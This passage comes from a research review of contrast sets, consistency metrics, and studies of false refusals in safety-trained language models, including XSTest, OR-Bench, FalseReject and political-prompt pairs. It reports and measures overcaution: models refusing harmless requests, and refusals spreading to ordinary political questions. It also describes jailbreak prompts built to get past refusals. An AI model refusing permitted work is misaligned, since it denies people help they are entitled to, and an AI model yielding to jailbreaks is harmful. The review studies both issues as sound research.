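Here x′ is an input similar to x, and y′ is its correct label. The function d measures how much two inputs differ, and ε is the largest difference allowed. This "boundary" is a collection of correctly labelled neighbours, not a line, and it does not depend on any model. A contrast set is a sample from this collection, and its labels usually differ from the original's. In practice, an expert judges whether an edit is small enough instead of calculating d.

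Adversarial examples are almost the opposite of contrast sets. Someone might misspell an insult so that a toxicity classifier no longer flags it, which changes the model's answer but not the correct one. In a contrast set, the correct answer changes, and the model fails if its own answer does not change too.

### Why experts write the items

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's designers write its contrast sets themselves, before releasing the dataset. The designers know which abilities the data should test, and this is hard to explain to crowd workers. Simple programs can paraphrase a text, but a program that could reliably edit a text to change the correct answer would usually have to know how to do the task already.

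The writers should also not see a model's answers while they edit, because their edits would drift towards that model's weaknesses. Using models to check finished items can instead make a benchmark too easy. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. If language models are used to validate the pairs, and their judgements match those of the model under test, the benchmark keeps the pairs that such models already get right.

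For most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits would take between 17 and 50 hours. The IMDb edits were slower, at about seven minutes per review (about 70 hours for 588 reviews, including checks), and editing sentences for grammatical parsing took 10 to 15 minutes each.

### The results of 2020

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and, for each dataset, tested a model that was among the best at the time. The table gives six of the results as percentages. Consistency counts the original item as well as its edits.

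| Dataset and task | Edits per original | Original test | Edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: sentiment of film reviews | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: is an argument for or against a claim? | 1 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
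| English parsing: what does a phrase belong to? | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The DROP accuracies are F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer. Consistency is hard to compare between rows because larger sets are harder to get entirely right. If a model answers 95% of items correctly and its errors are independent, it gets 90% of pairs entirely right but only 77% of groups of five.

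The edits were not much harder for people. Team members answered at least 100 originals and as many edits for each of four datasets, avoiding items they had written. Their accuracy fell by 0.4 points on IMDb and 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, while the models' accuracy fell by 9.6 and 4.6. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader knows whom or what a word refers to, people lost 6.8 points and the model 15.1, so some of those edits were probably harder or less clear than the originals.

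The parsing result shows what an ordinary test can miss. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase that starts with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". This type of parser linked 95.7% of words correctly on a standard English test, but it got both sentences right in only 17.3% of pairs like this one. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it relied mostly on the words "demanded talks with" and ignored what followed. An ordinary test set would be unlikely to expose this, because the same three words rarely occur in it twice.

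Contrast sets can also show where a model is weak if the writers record what each edit changes. In a sample of 100 DROP edits, the model scored 67.5 when an edit added a reasoning step, 53.2 when it inverted part of the question ("shortest" to "longest"), and 47.3 when it changed the order of events.

### What a consistency score means

Suppose the two members of each pair in a test have different correct labels. A model that relies on a word both members share gives them the same label, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency, the share of pairs with both labels correct, is 0%. A chat assistant that refuses both "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" makes this mistake. Random guessing also gives 50% accuracy, but its consistency is 25%, the baseline that *SciClaimEval* (2026) gives for its pairs of scientific evidence.

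At 80% accuracy, the model makes 40 errors in 200 items. If the errors fall in 40 different pairs, consistency is 60%. If they fall in only 20 pairs, with both members wrong, it is 80%. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, derive the general limits for pairs, where α is accuracy and γ is consistency:

max(0, 2α − 1) ≤ γ ≤ α

BERT's result on IMDb is at the bottom of this range. It misclassified 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones, and it got at least one review wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. Since the first two rates add up to 22%, BERT almost never missed both reviews in a pair. There are only two labels, so when it got exactly one review right, it had given both the same label. It did this in about 22% of the pairs, even though the sentiment had reversed.

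Johnson and Marasović propose a further measure, relative consistency, which asks how a model's consistency compares with that of other models with the same accuracy. Take n pairs with a correct answers in total. The share of possible arrangements in which exactly c pairs are fully correct is:

C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. The first factor counts the ways to choose the fully correct pairs, the second counts the ways to choose the pairs with one correct answer, and the third counts the ways to choose which answer in each of those pairs is correct. Relative consistency is the sum of these shares for every value of c up to the model's own. For example, two correct answers can be arranged across two pairs in six ways, two of which put both in the same pair. A model with one consistent pair therefore scores 100%, and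 a model with none scores 67%.

In a large test, a random arrangement gives a consistency of about α². The table compares this with four of the 2020 results, taking α as the average of the accuracies on originals and edits.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Possible consistency | About α² | Actual consistency | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parsing | 55.3 | 11–55 | 31 | 17.3 | about 0 |
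| PERSPECTRUM | 88.0 | 76–88 | 77 | 78.8 | 97.6 |
| ROPES | 40.1 | 0–40 | 16 | 17.6 | 97.8 |
| MC-TACO | 26.0 | 0–26 | 7 | 8.0 | 95.2 |

ROPES tests the ability to apply a background passage to a new situation, and MC-TACO tests common sense about time. The parser and the ROPES model have nearly the same consistency, but the parser's is far below what would be expected by chance given its accuracy, while the ROPES model's is slightly above.

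Whether to compare models by consistency or relative consistency depends on the purpose of the comparison. In one of Johnson and Marasović's examples, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency has a relative consistency of 93%, while a model with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency has a relative consistency of only 37%. The second model is clearly better to use. Relative consistency is meant for researchers who want to know which training method makes a model treat related items consistently.

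The calculation assumes that all items are equally difficult, which the 2020 results contradict. On MC-TACO the model got 38% of the originals and 14% of the edits right, so its consistency could not exceed 14%, although the formula allows 26%. A high relative consistency is also weaker evidence than a low one, because it rises when errors fall in the same pairs. If there are only two labels, a model that gets both members of a pair wrong has changed its answer, but in the wrong direction.

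Results on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negations, suggest that relative consistency can be low because a model repeats its answer when an edit reverses the correct one. Crowd workers edited each passage by paraphrasing the negation, changing what it applied to, or removing it. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) argues that consistency across these versions matters more than accuracy, because a model that understands negation should answer correctly for all of them. Johnson and Marasović tested UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model from 2022, whose large version was 66% to 67% accurate for each kind of edit. It got both members right in 58% of the paraphrase pairs, but in only 43% and 42% of the pairs for the other two kinds of edit. Its relative consistency was 100% for paraphrases, which leave the correct answer unchanged, and 17% and 10% for the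 other edits, which can reverse it.

### Language models in 2026

The models of 2020 are far out of date, and newer ones have little trouble with simple reversals. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions, each with four rewrites. One question states that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. One rewrite asks whether the ground is *not* wet, which reverses the answer. Most of the other rewrites keep the answer the same.

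| Model | Original question | Reversed question | Both right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 94.6 | 93.5–94.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 97.5–98.6 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 96.9 | 92.0–95.1 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 98.6 | 95.5–96.9 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 99.1 | 97.7–98.6 | 96.9 |

Gu and Chen describe the "Reversed question" column as the share of families in which a model got both questions right. For three models, these figures are higher than accuracy on the original question alone, which is impossible under that description, so they probably measure accuracy on the reversed question only. If so, the share of families with both questions right lies within the range given in the "Both right" column.

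The last column mostly tests whether a model keeps its answer when it should. GPT-5.4-mini did worst when the rewrite replaced "if it rains, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". A single consistency score can also hide large changes. When GPT-5.4 reasoned more before answering, its overall score stayed at 86.6%, but its score rose from 50% to 94% on nested negations and fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". On 119 of the 250 "all" and "some" questions, it wrongly replied that the answer could not be determined.

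Scientific evidence is harder for models. The *SciClaimEval* annotators took claims that a table or figure supported and changed the evidence so that it no longer did, for instance by altering a number or swapping two entries in a chart's legend. The claim stays the same, so its wording does not reveal the label. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on one item at a time. Claude Fable 5 labelled both versions correctly for 74.4% of the claims, GPT-5.6 Sol for 70.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 for 67.6%. Their macro F1 scores were much higher, from 83% to 86%.

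The official results of the contest built on this dataset were higher still. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two best systems got 98.1% of pairs right, one of them with some human review. But all six top-ranked systems used the fact that nearly every claim appears twice, once with each label. Most compared the two versions and gave them opposite labels.

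A system that always gives the two items in a pair opposite labels gets both right or both wrong, so its consistency equals its accuracy. The University of Southampton's system did this and scored 85.9% on both measures. TakasuLab's system judged each item alone and was slightly more accurate, at 86.5%, but its consistency was only 73.8%. Relative consistency would favour the Southampton system, although its advantage came from a rule that relies on the test's pairing. A scientist checking a paper could not use that rule, because they have one table and no altered copy to compare it with.

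Bao and colleagues found that this rule raised Claude Fable 5's consistency on the development data from 74.4% to 95.7%. In 27% of the pairs, a combination of three other models gave both versions the same label, but its confidence scores usually still favoured the correct version. The edit had often moved the scores in the right direction, but not across the cut-off between "supported" and "refuted". Moving the cut-off for all claims at once improved consistency by at most half a point.

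### What success and failure imply

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of contrast sets. Failing one shows that the model's decision boundary is wrong near the original item, but passing one does not show that the boundary is right there, because nobody can write and label every text close to the original. For example, a model may notice a changed verb but miss a changed number.

A model can also pass a contrast set while relying on a spurious cue in the edited words. If annotators for an NLI contrast set often turn entailments into contradictions by inserting "no", a model can earn a high consistency score by answering "contradiction" whenever it sees "no" and "entailment" otherwise.

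A model's errors on a contrast set are informative only if the labels are correct. When Bao and colleagues examined their system's errors, they found changes that had not refuted the claim, such as one that made a result more statistically significant. The organisers confirmed three clear cases. Bao and colleagues also argue that most of the remaining errors involve swapped legends or categories, which they say no model could detect from the image. This is doubtful, because the task is to judge the claim against the chart as shown. A model that reads the new legend should be able to detect that the claim no longer fits, even without evidence of a swap. Their own system also got 89% of the legend pairs right, which would be very unlikely if the swaps had left no usable sign.

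A perfect score needs the same scrutiny. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, wrote 163 sentence pairs in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, to test whether classifiers can tell misogyny from objections to it. Half of the 144 sentences with a slur are misogynistic, so flagging every slur is right half the time. The best conventional classifier reached 93% accuracy and 82% consistency on these sentences. A recent large language model got a perfect score, but it had helped create the test, so its answers are not an independent check on the labels. The paper labels one of its main examples misogynistic, but the sentence says that someone called a woman a slur, which could just as well be a report of abuse.

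### Training on edits like those in the test

Contrast sets lose much of their value when a model trains on edits made in the same way, because the model can learn the editors' habits instead of the task. That may be why training on edits helped so much on edited SNLI pairs but had no advantage over ordinary data on MNLI.

Newer tests have the same weakness. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) found that BERT and RoBERTa exceeded 99% on several parts of two negation tests, NMoNLI and ScoNe-NLI, after fine-tuning on the tests' own training examples. Those scores did little to show which model understood negation better, so they trained on ordinary SNLI instead. Matching training data does not guarantee high scores, though. After fine-tuning on CondaQA's own training questions, a large RoBERTa model answered 54.1% of the test questions correctly and was consistent on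 only 13.6% of the groups.

Yadav and Bhardwaj show how repeated sentence patterns affect test scores, using an older set of 500 Hinglish comments that contained only 61 templates. When a random split put the same templates in both training and test data, simple classifiers reached a macro F1 of about 1.00. When they kept each template entirely on one side of the split, the averages fell to between 0.66 and 0.93. Holding out whole templates is therefore a fairer test than holding out random sentences. For label-flipping edits, the equivalent is to hold out whole perturbation types, because gains on one type may not carry over to others. Measuring out-of-distribution accuracy still requires unedited text from another source.

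## Does adding harmless prompts with alarming words reduce false refusals?

In three published experiments, models refused fewer harmless requests after training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In two of the three, they also answered more harmful prompts than after the alternative safety training. None of the experiments compared these prompts with the same number of ordinary harmless ones, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from the resemblance.

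Adding harmless prompts with alarming words applies term balancing to refusals. Röttger and colleagues suggested that remedies for classifiers that rely too much on single words might also reduce false refusals. The classifier experiments give reasons to check how much data the baseline had, whether the researchers made the test prompts in the same way as the training prompts, and whether the model complied with more harmful requests after the change.

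### XSTest and OR-Bench

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a dangerous word in another sense ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or with a harmless target, such as gutting a fish. Others set violence in a video game, ask for a definition, ask about a historical event, or request the private details of a fictional character. Two types combine discrimination with nonsense, such as asking why white grapes should not have children. The team then made minimal edits to these prompts to produce 200 unsafe contrasts. In four types, each unsafe prompt contrasts with two safe ones.

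Annotators read every response and labelled it full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. They counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if the answer was wrong, and a response that only suggested an alternative activity as full refusal. In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. A Mistral model without a system prompt refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe ones.

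Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of such prompts in *OR-Bench*. Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with few safety restrictions, produced 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories. It then rewrote each one as five prompts meant to sound harmful but be safe to answer. For instance, a question about killing a person could become a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. The instructions ruled out words like "legal" and "safe", which would have revealed that the prompt was harmless. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless, and a rejected rewrite could still be kept if a model's answer to it turned out to be safe. This left 80,000 prompts. About 1,300 that at least three leading models refused form a subset called OR-Bench-Hard.

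Some prompts in the hard subset probably deserve refusal. Cui and colleagues compared the voting models with expert labels and found that the models accepted 96% of the harmless prompts and 16% of the harmful ones. If 10% of the rewrites were harmful, 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be harmful too. The team says the true share is lower, but 1.8% of 80,000 is about 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Leading models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so the harmful prompts that were accepted should be concentrated in that subset.

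GPT-4 judged the responses to the hard subset. Across 32 models, those that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A low false refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate for harmful prompts.

Jordan (2026) reports more recent refusal rates in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. Jordan sent each prompt once to six commercial models in August 2026 and counted a response as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. The table gives these rates in percent. The last column covers StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

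| Model | XSTest, safe prompts | OR-Bench-Hard | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 80.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 94.9 |

XSTest can barely distinguish these models any more, since 0.4% is a single prompt. OR-Bench-Hard still separates them clearly.

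The figures for Opus 5 leave out requests that a separate classifier stopped before or during the response. The classifier blocked 1.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard and 16.3% of StrongREJECT. In total, 23.6% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts went unanswered, nearly three quarters of them because of the classifier. Training the language model to refuse less would not have prevented the classifier's blocks.

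### Harmless wording from harmful prompts

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that alarming words are only part of the problem. A harmful request, such as one for help with a fake customer testimonial, also contains harmless phrases like "Can you help me" and "create a video". If training pairs every such request with a refusal, these harmless phrases, which the paper calls refusal triggers, predict refusal as reliably as the harmful ones.

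To extract the triggers, GPT-4o first lists the harmless events in a harmful training prompt. It then rewrites the prompt, changing only what is necessary to remove the harm. For example, a question about how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about how to access the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". If GPT-4o refuses to answer the rewrite, the extraction starts again. The experiments used 248 of these harmless prompts.

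Each of these prompts has a harmful counterpart in the training data, so the method resembles CAD. But the team uses the prompts as a source of harmless text with the right wording and does not train on them as matched pairs. In the example, the rewrite also drops "break into" and "steal", so it gives the model no harmless example of either. If many rewrites add words like "legally", those words could become new cues, as "no" did when crowd workers used it to write contradictions.

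Training combines the harmful and harmless prompts in one loss, with α setting their relative weight:

total loss = α × loss on harmful prompts + (1 − α) × loss on harmless prompts

Xue and colleagues tested whether models learn the triggers by training an uncensored version of Llama 3 with α at 0.2. The model refused less than 4% of the trigger prompts before this training and 71% afterwards. It refused 64% of versions that could omit one detail of the trigger prompt, and 45% of versions that could omit any number. False refusals became less common as prompts grew less similar to the harmful training data, but they did not depend on exact wording.

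The main experiment compared the 248 trigger prompts with about 22,000 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The table gives refusal rates in percent. The first four tests contain harmless prompts: general requests from the Koala dataset, school math problems from GSM8K, the harmless half of JailbreakBench (JBB), and OR-Bench-Hard. The last two, SorryBench and HEx-PHI, contain harmful prompts.

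| Model and harmless data | Koala | GSM8K | JBB, harmless | OR-Bench-Hard | SorryBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 5.0 | 0.0 | 10 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 57.2 | 95.8 | 96 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 100 |
| Llama 3, triggers | 21.1 | 1.0 | 56 | 59.2 | 92.1 | 97.9 |
| Llama 3 (RL), Alpaca | 6.7 | 0.0 | 67 | 98.5 | 91.8 | 99.7 |
| Llama 3 (RL), triggers | 4.4 | 0.0 | 18 | 57.1 | 74.7 | 90.3 |
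| Qwen2.5, before training | 3.3 | 0.0 | 6 | 10.4 | 9.3 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 43.3 | 30.4 | 90 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5, triggers | 15.0 | 0.0 | 75 | 51.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 |
| Llama 2, before training | 7.8 | 0.2 | 56 | 4.9 | 52.4 | 37.6 |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 33.3 | 51.2 | 92 | 99.9 | 81.8 | 96.7 |
| Llama 2, triggers | 12.2 | 1.0 | 39 | 55.3 | 74.9 | 94.2 |

The rows marked RL show results from reinforcement learning, which rewarded suitable responses instead of training on example answers. The Qwen2.5 model was an uncensored version. The harmful prompts for Llama 2 included an attack meant to prevent refusal.

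The 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca serve as a random-data control, as random Wikipedia passages did for Dixon and colleagues. The 248 trigger prompts led to fewer false refusals than the Alpaca instructions on nearly every harmless test, and never to more, so the amount of harmless data cannot explain their advantage.

The size of that advantage is less certain, because the Alpaca models did implausibly badly. After ordinary fine-tuning with Alpaca, Llama 3 refused 96% of the school mathematics problems, even though it had just been trained on thousands of answered instructions. Reinforcement learning with the same data produced no such refusals. The training settings may have suited Alpaca poorly, and a better-tuned control might have closed much of the gap.

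Xue and colleagues ran a smaller but more convincing test, in which they replaced the trigger prompts for Llama 3 with the versions that left out details, presumably in equal number. Refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55% when the rewrite could leave out one detail, and to 60% when it could leave out any number. So it mattered how closely the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones, even with similar amounts of text from the same writer.

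The paper claims that the method reduced false refusals below their level before training, but its figures support this in only two of 20 comparisons: Koala for Llama 3 with reinforcement learning, and JailbreakBench for Llama 2. The starting figure of 4.9% for Llama 2 on OR-Bench-Hard is also doubtful, since Cui and colleagues reported 87.4% for a Llama 2 model of the same size.

Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for keywords, which can misclassify responses. When Jordan used this method, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when judges classified the responses, because the model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered.

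Most of the tests did not resemble the training prompts. Koala and GSM8K contain ordinary requests and problems, so the improvement on them cannot come from familiarity with rewritten prompts. OR-Bench-Hard is more similar, since a language model also wrote its prompts by making harmful ones harmless, yet the models refused more than half of them.

Models trained with trigger prompts answered more harmful prompts than those trained with Alpaca in all four settings. On SorryBench, the share of harmful prompts that Llama 3 answered rose from 1.4% to 8.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and from 8.2% to 25.3% with reinforcement learning. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because a model that refuses nearly every prompt also refuses nearly all the harmful ones.

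### FalseReject

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger dataset, with about 15,000 training prompts and 1,100 test prompts across 44 safety topics. A language model first extracts people, places, objects and concepts from harmful prompts, along with their relationships. A second model uses this information to write a prompt that seems harmful but is not, and a third judges whether it is safe. The program keeps a prompt only if at least one of several test models refuses it and a final check finds it harmless. Otherwise, the second model tries again using the feedback.

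People then selected test prompts that seemed sensitive but that a model could safely answer given enough context. These prompts are more ambiguous than "How can I kill a Python process?", and some refusals are easier to defend. In Jordan's tests, model-written refusals ranged from 15.2% for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Each training answer distinguishes safe and unsafe readings of the request, answers the safe one in detail, warns about the unsafe one and closes with advice to be careful. Zhang and colleagues added 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 from Tulu-3, a general collection of instructions and answers. The baseline used only the Tulu-3 examples, so it had about 10% less data.

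The table gives the percentage of acceptable responses, first without the FalseReject examples and then with them.

| Model | FalseReject test | OR-Bench-Hard | SorryBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 65.5 / 99.2 | 53.3 / 77.5 | 91.8 / 94.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 57.4 / 98.8 | 44.6 / 64.7 | 94.7 / 95.6 |

Three smaller models improved by 26 to 31 points on the FalseReject test. Two of them have identical scores on OR-Bench-Hard, probably because of a copying error.

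The gains were largest on prompts made the same way as the training data. Llama-3 improved by 41 points on the FalseReject test but by 20 on OR-Bench-Hard, where more than a third of its responses were still outright refusals. The OR-Bench-Hard gain is better evidence that the training transfers to other kinds of prompts, though language models wrote both sets.

Harmful compliance did not rise on SorryBench, but the scoring makes this result hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues divided responses into direct refusal, full compliance and "safe partial compliance", which means engaging with a request without giving harmful content. They accepted partial compliance for both harmless and harmful prompts. The added examples train models to explain the safe reading of a prompt and warn about the unsafe one. A model that always did this could score 100% on both kinds of prompt without distinguishing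 them.

An experiment with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, suggests that the form of the training answers had a large effect. Llama-3 8B trained only on general reasoning examples gave acceptable responses to 97% of the FalseReject test prompts but only 33% of the harmful SorryBench prompts. Adding FalseReject examples with written reasoning raised the SorryBench score to 98%. Since the added prompts were meant to be harmless, the model must have learned its caution from the answers. Training on ordinary prompts with equally cautious answers, as a control, would show how much the alarming wording contributed.

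### Harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The WildJailbreak dataset contains jailbreaks and harmless requests written in the same elaborate style. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) used both kinds of prompt to train two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters.

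To choose the harmful prompts, they generated 64 responses to each of 5,000 jailbreaks and had three judge models label every response. They kept the prompts that sometimes but not always produced a harmful response, about 2,400 for each model, and paired each with one of the model's own safe responses. They then trained on either a random half of these prompts or the half that most often produced harmful responses. In the mixed versions, they alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, each paired with the model's own answer.

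The table lists percentages for the larger model first, then the smaller one. The harmful prompts come from WildJailbreak. WildGuardMix is another safety dataset, and it also supplied the plain prompts.

| Training prompts | Harmful prompts answered | Jailbreak-style harmless refused, WildJailbreak | Jailbreak-style harmless refused, WildGuardMix | Plain harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 / 20.1 | 22.4 / 14.3 | 20.2 / 21.8 | 4.5 / 5.1 |
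| Plain harmless only | 12.8 / 11.8 | 32.4 / 17.6 | 28.4 / 28.1 | 4.7 / 4.1 |
| Harmful, random half | 3.1 / 0.9 | 78.6 / 91.4 | 74.3 / 92.3 | 35.7 / 43.5 |
| Harmful, hardest half | 2.1 / 1.1 | 83.8 / 90.0 | 80.4 / 94.1 | 32.0 / 55.1 |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9 / 6.8 | 30.0 / 52.4 | 39.8 / 54.5 | 16.7 / 13.7 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1 / 3.4 | 49.0 / 66.2 | 51.2 / 72.5 | 14.3 / 19.0 |

Training only on harmful prompts made both models refuse most harmless prompts in jailbreak style. Training on plain harmless prompts had a much smaller effect, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the increase. Mixing in the harmless look-alikes reversed much of the increase, but false refusals stayed above their original level on every test. The models therefore did not fully learn to ignore the jailbreak style, even when it occurred equally often with answers and refusals.

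The mixed training sets were twice as large as the harmful-only sets, and Gupta and colleagues did not train any model on harmful prompts mixed with plain harmless ones. They argue that plain prompts would not address the problem, because false refusals occur mainly on prompts that look like jailbreaks. But harmful-only training also made the models refuse a third to a half of the plain prompts, which weakens this argument. Mixing in plain prompts might have prevented many of those refusals, and perhaps some refusals of the jailbreak-like prompts too.

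The improvement carried over to prompts from another dataset. With the random half, mixing lowered the larger model's refusals by 49 percentage points on WildJailbreak's harmless test prompts and by 35 on those from WildGuardMix. The smaller model's refusals fell by 39 and 38 points, respectively. However, some researchers worked on both datasets, so WildGuardMix is not a fully independent test.

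Mixing made both models answer more harmful prompts, whichever selection of harmful prompts they were trained on. For the larger model trained on the random half, the share answered rose from 3.1% to 7.9%. If harmless and harmful prompts in this style were equally common, mixing would prevent about ten false refusals for each additional harmful answer. Röttger and colleagues consider some false refusals acceptable when they make a model significantly safer, so a developer who thinks a harmful answer is more than ten times as bad as a false refusal should reject mixing. Training on the hardest half instead led to fewer harmful answers but more false refusals.

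Mixing cancelled the larger model's safety gain on WildGuardMix's harmful prompts. That model answered 3.2% of them before training, 0.9% after training on the random half alone, and 4.4% after training on the mixture.

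## Do matched harmful and harmless prompts teach a refusal rule that transfers?

Training on matched prompts taught models to answer new harmless prompts of the same kind, but in the clearest test it did not help with other kinds of harmless prompt. The harmless look-alikes described so far resembled harmful prompts in general. Xue and colleagues, for instance, matched theirs to the refusal triggers found across the harmful data. A pair of prompts that share a subject but differ in what the user wants done is closer to a label-flipping edit.

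### Political questions and political propaganda

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) consider an assistant that should answer factual questions about politics but refuse to write propaganda. In one of their pairs, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in carrying out the country's 2020 refugee policy, while the harmful prompt tells the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. Many people would call the second request ordinary opinion writing, and the researchers leave it to whoever deploys the model to decide what it should refuse.

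A program builds each pair from a harmful training prompt by writing two new prompts about the same person, event or institution. One is a request for facts, history or an explanation, and the other is a request for persuasion, incitement, demeaning content or something similar. The target mix is 40% clear cases, 40% borderline cases and 20% mixed cases. The program discards malformed or off-topic pairs.

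The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, on 32,405 harmful political prompts with refusals, then repeated the training with 4,986 harmless halves of pairs added. Qwen3-8B had written the refusals itself, under instructions to refuse. On harmless prompts, the training minimises a different quantity, which compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self:

loss on harmless prompts = Σ p₀(w) × log [ p₀(w) / p(w) ]

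Here p₀(w) is the original model's probability for the next word or word fragment w, and p(w) is the probability after training. The loss is zero when the two models agree. The harmless prompts therefore preserve the model's original behaviour while the harmful ones change it.

The test set contains 1,539 new pairs. The program that built the training pairs also built these, and every prompt is about politics, although López-Ávila and colleagues call the set out-of-distribution. Its source prompts came from an earlier version of the team's pipeline, which used different subtopics and did not control length. The team has not finished checking for near-duplicates between the training and test prompts.

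Adding the harmless halves to the training data lowered false refusals on the test pairs from 32.9% to 4.2% after four passes through the data. Refusals of the harmful halves also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. If harmful and harmless prompts were equally common, the model would make about seven fewer false refusals for each additional harmful prompt it answered.

These rates also put bounds on contrast consistency, which here means the share of pairs in which the model handles both prompts correctly. Without the added prompts, it could not exceed 67%, because the model answered only 67% of the harmless prompts. With them, it was at least 84%, even if every error fell in a different pair. The model therefore got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, rather than just refusing less often.

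A second comparison used two models, twelve passes through the data and a slightly different set of refusals. The baseline already included 5,000 harmless prompts from SafeChain, a general safety dataset. The other version added the harmless halves of 5,000 political pairs. The table gives refusal rates in percent, first without the added halves and then with them.

| Model | Harmful halves | Harmless halves | XSTest, safe prompts |
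|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.6 / 87.8 | 53.0 / 4.6 | 13.2 / 13.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.3 / 81.0 | 82.0 / 28.7 | 18.0 / 19.2 |

Without the pairs, the DeepSeek model refused harmless political questions almost as often as requests for propaganda, so it had mostly learned to refuse politics. Harmless SafeChain prompts on other subjects had not prevented this. But the experiment did not test whether 5,000 ordinary political questions that match no harmful prompt would have worked just as well as the pairs. The pairs also made the training set about 11% larger, which might account for some of their effect.

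The pairs had no measurable effect on XSTest. The DeepSeek model's 1.2-point increase amounts to three prompts. When López-Ávila and colleagues repeated some Qwen3-8B runs with a different random seed, false refusals varied by up to 8 points on XSTest and up to 6.5 points on the harmless halves. Qwen3-8B's 48-point drop on the harmless halves is far larger than that variation.

A separate set of 11,955 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words did lower false refusals on XSTest. Ten of that set's 18 categories correspond to XSTest's ten categories. Each kind of harmless data thus helped with test prompts that resembled it.

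Refusals transfer to other topics much more easily than the correction does. In one run, training Qwen3-8B only on refusals of harmful political prompts raised its false refusal rate on XSTest from 2% to 74%, although few XSTest prompts are about politics. The same training lowered the rate of unsafe responses on three general sets of harmful prompts from 26.3% to 0.1%.

### Why refusals spread to harmless prompts

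In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As training went on, the models refused a growing share of both harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. By the end, they refused over 20% of the look-alikes.

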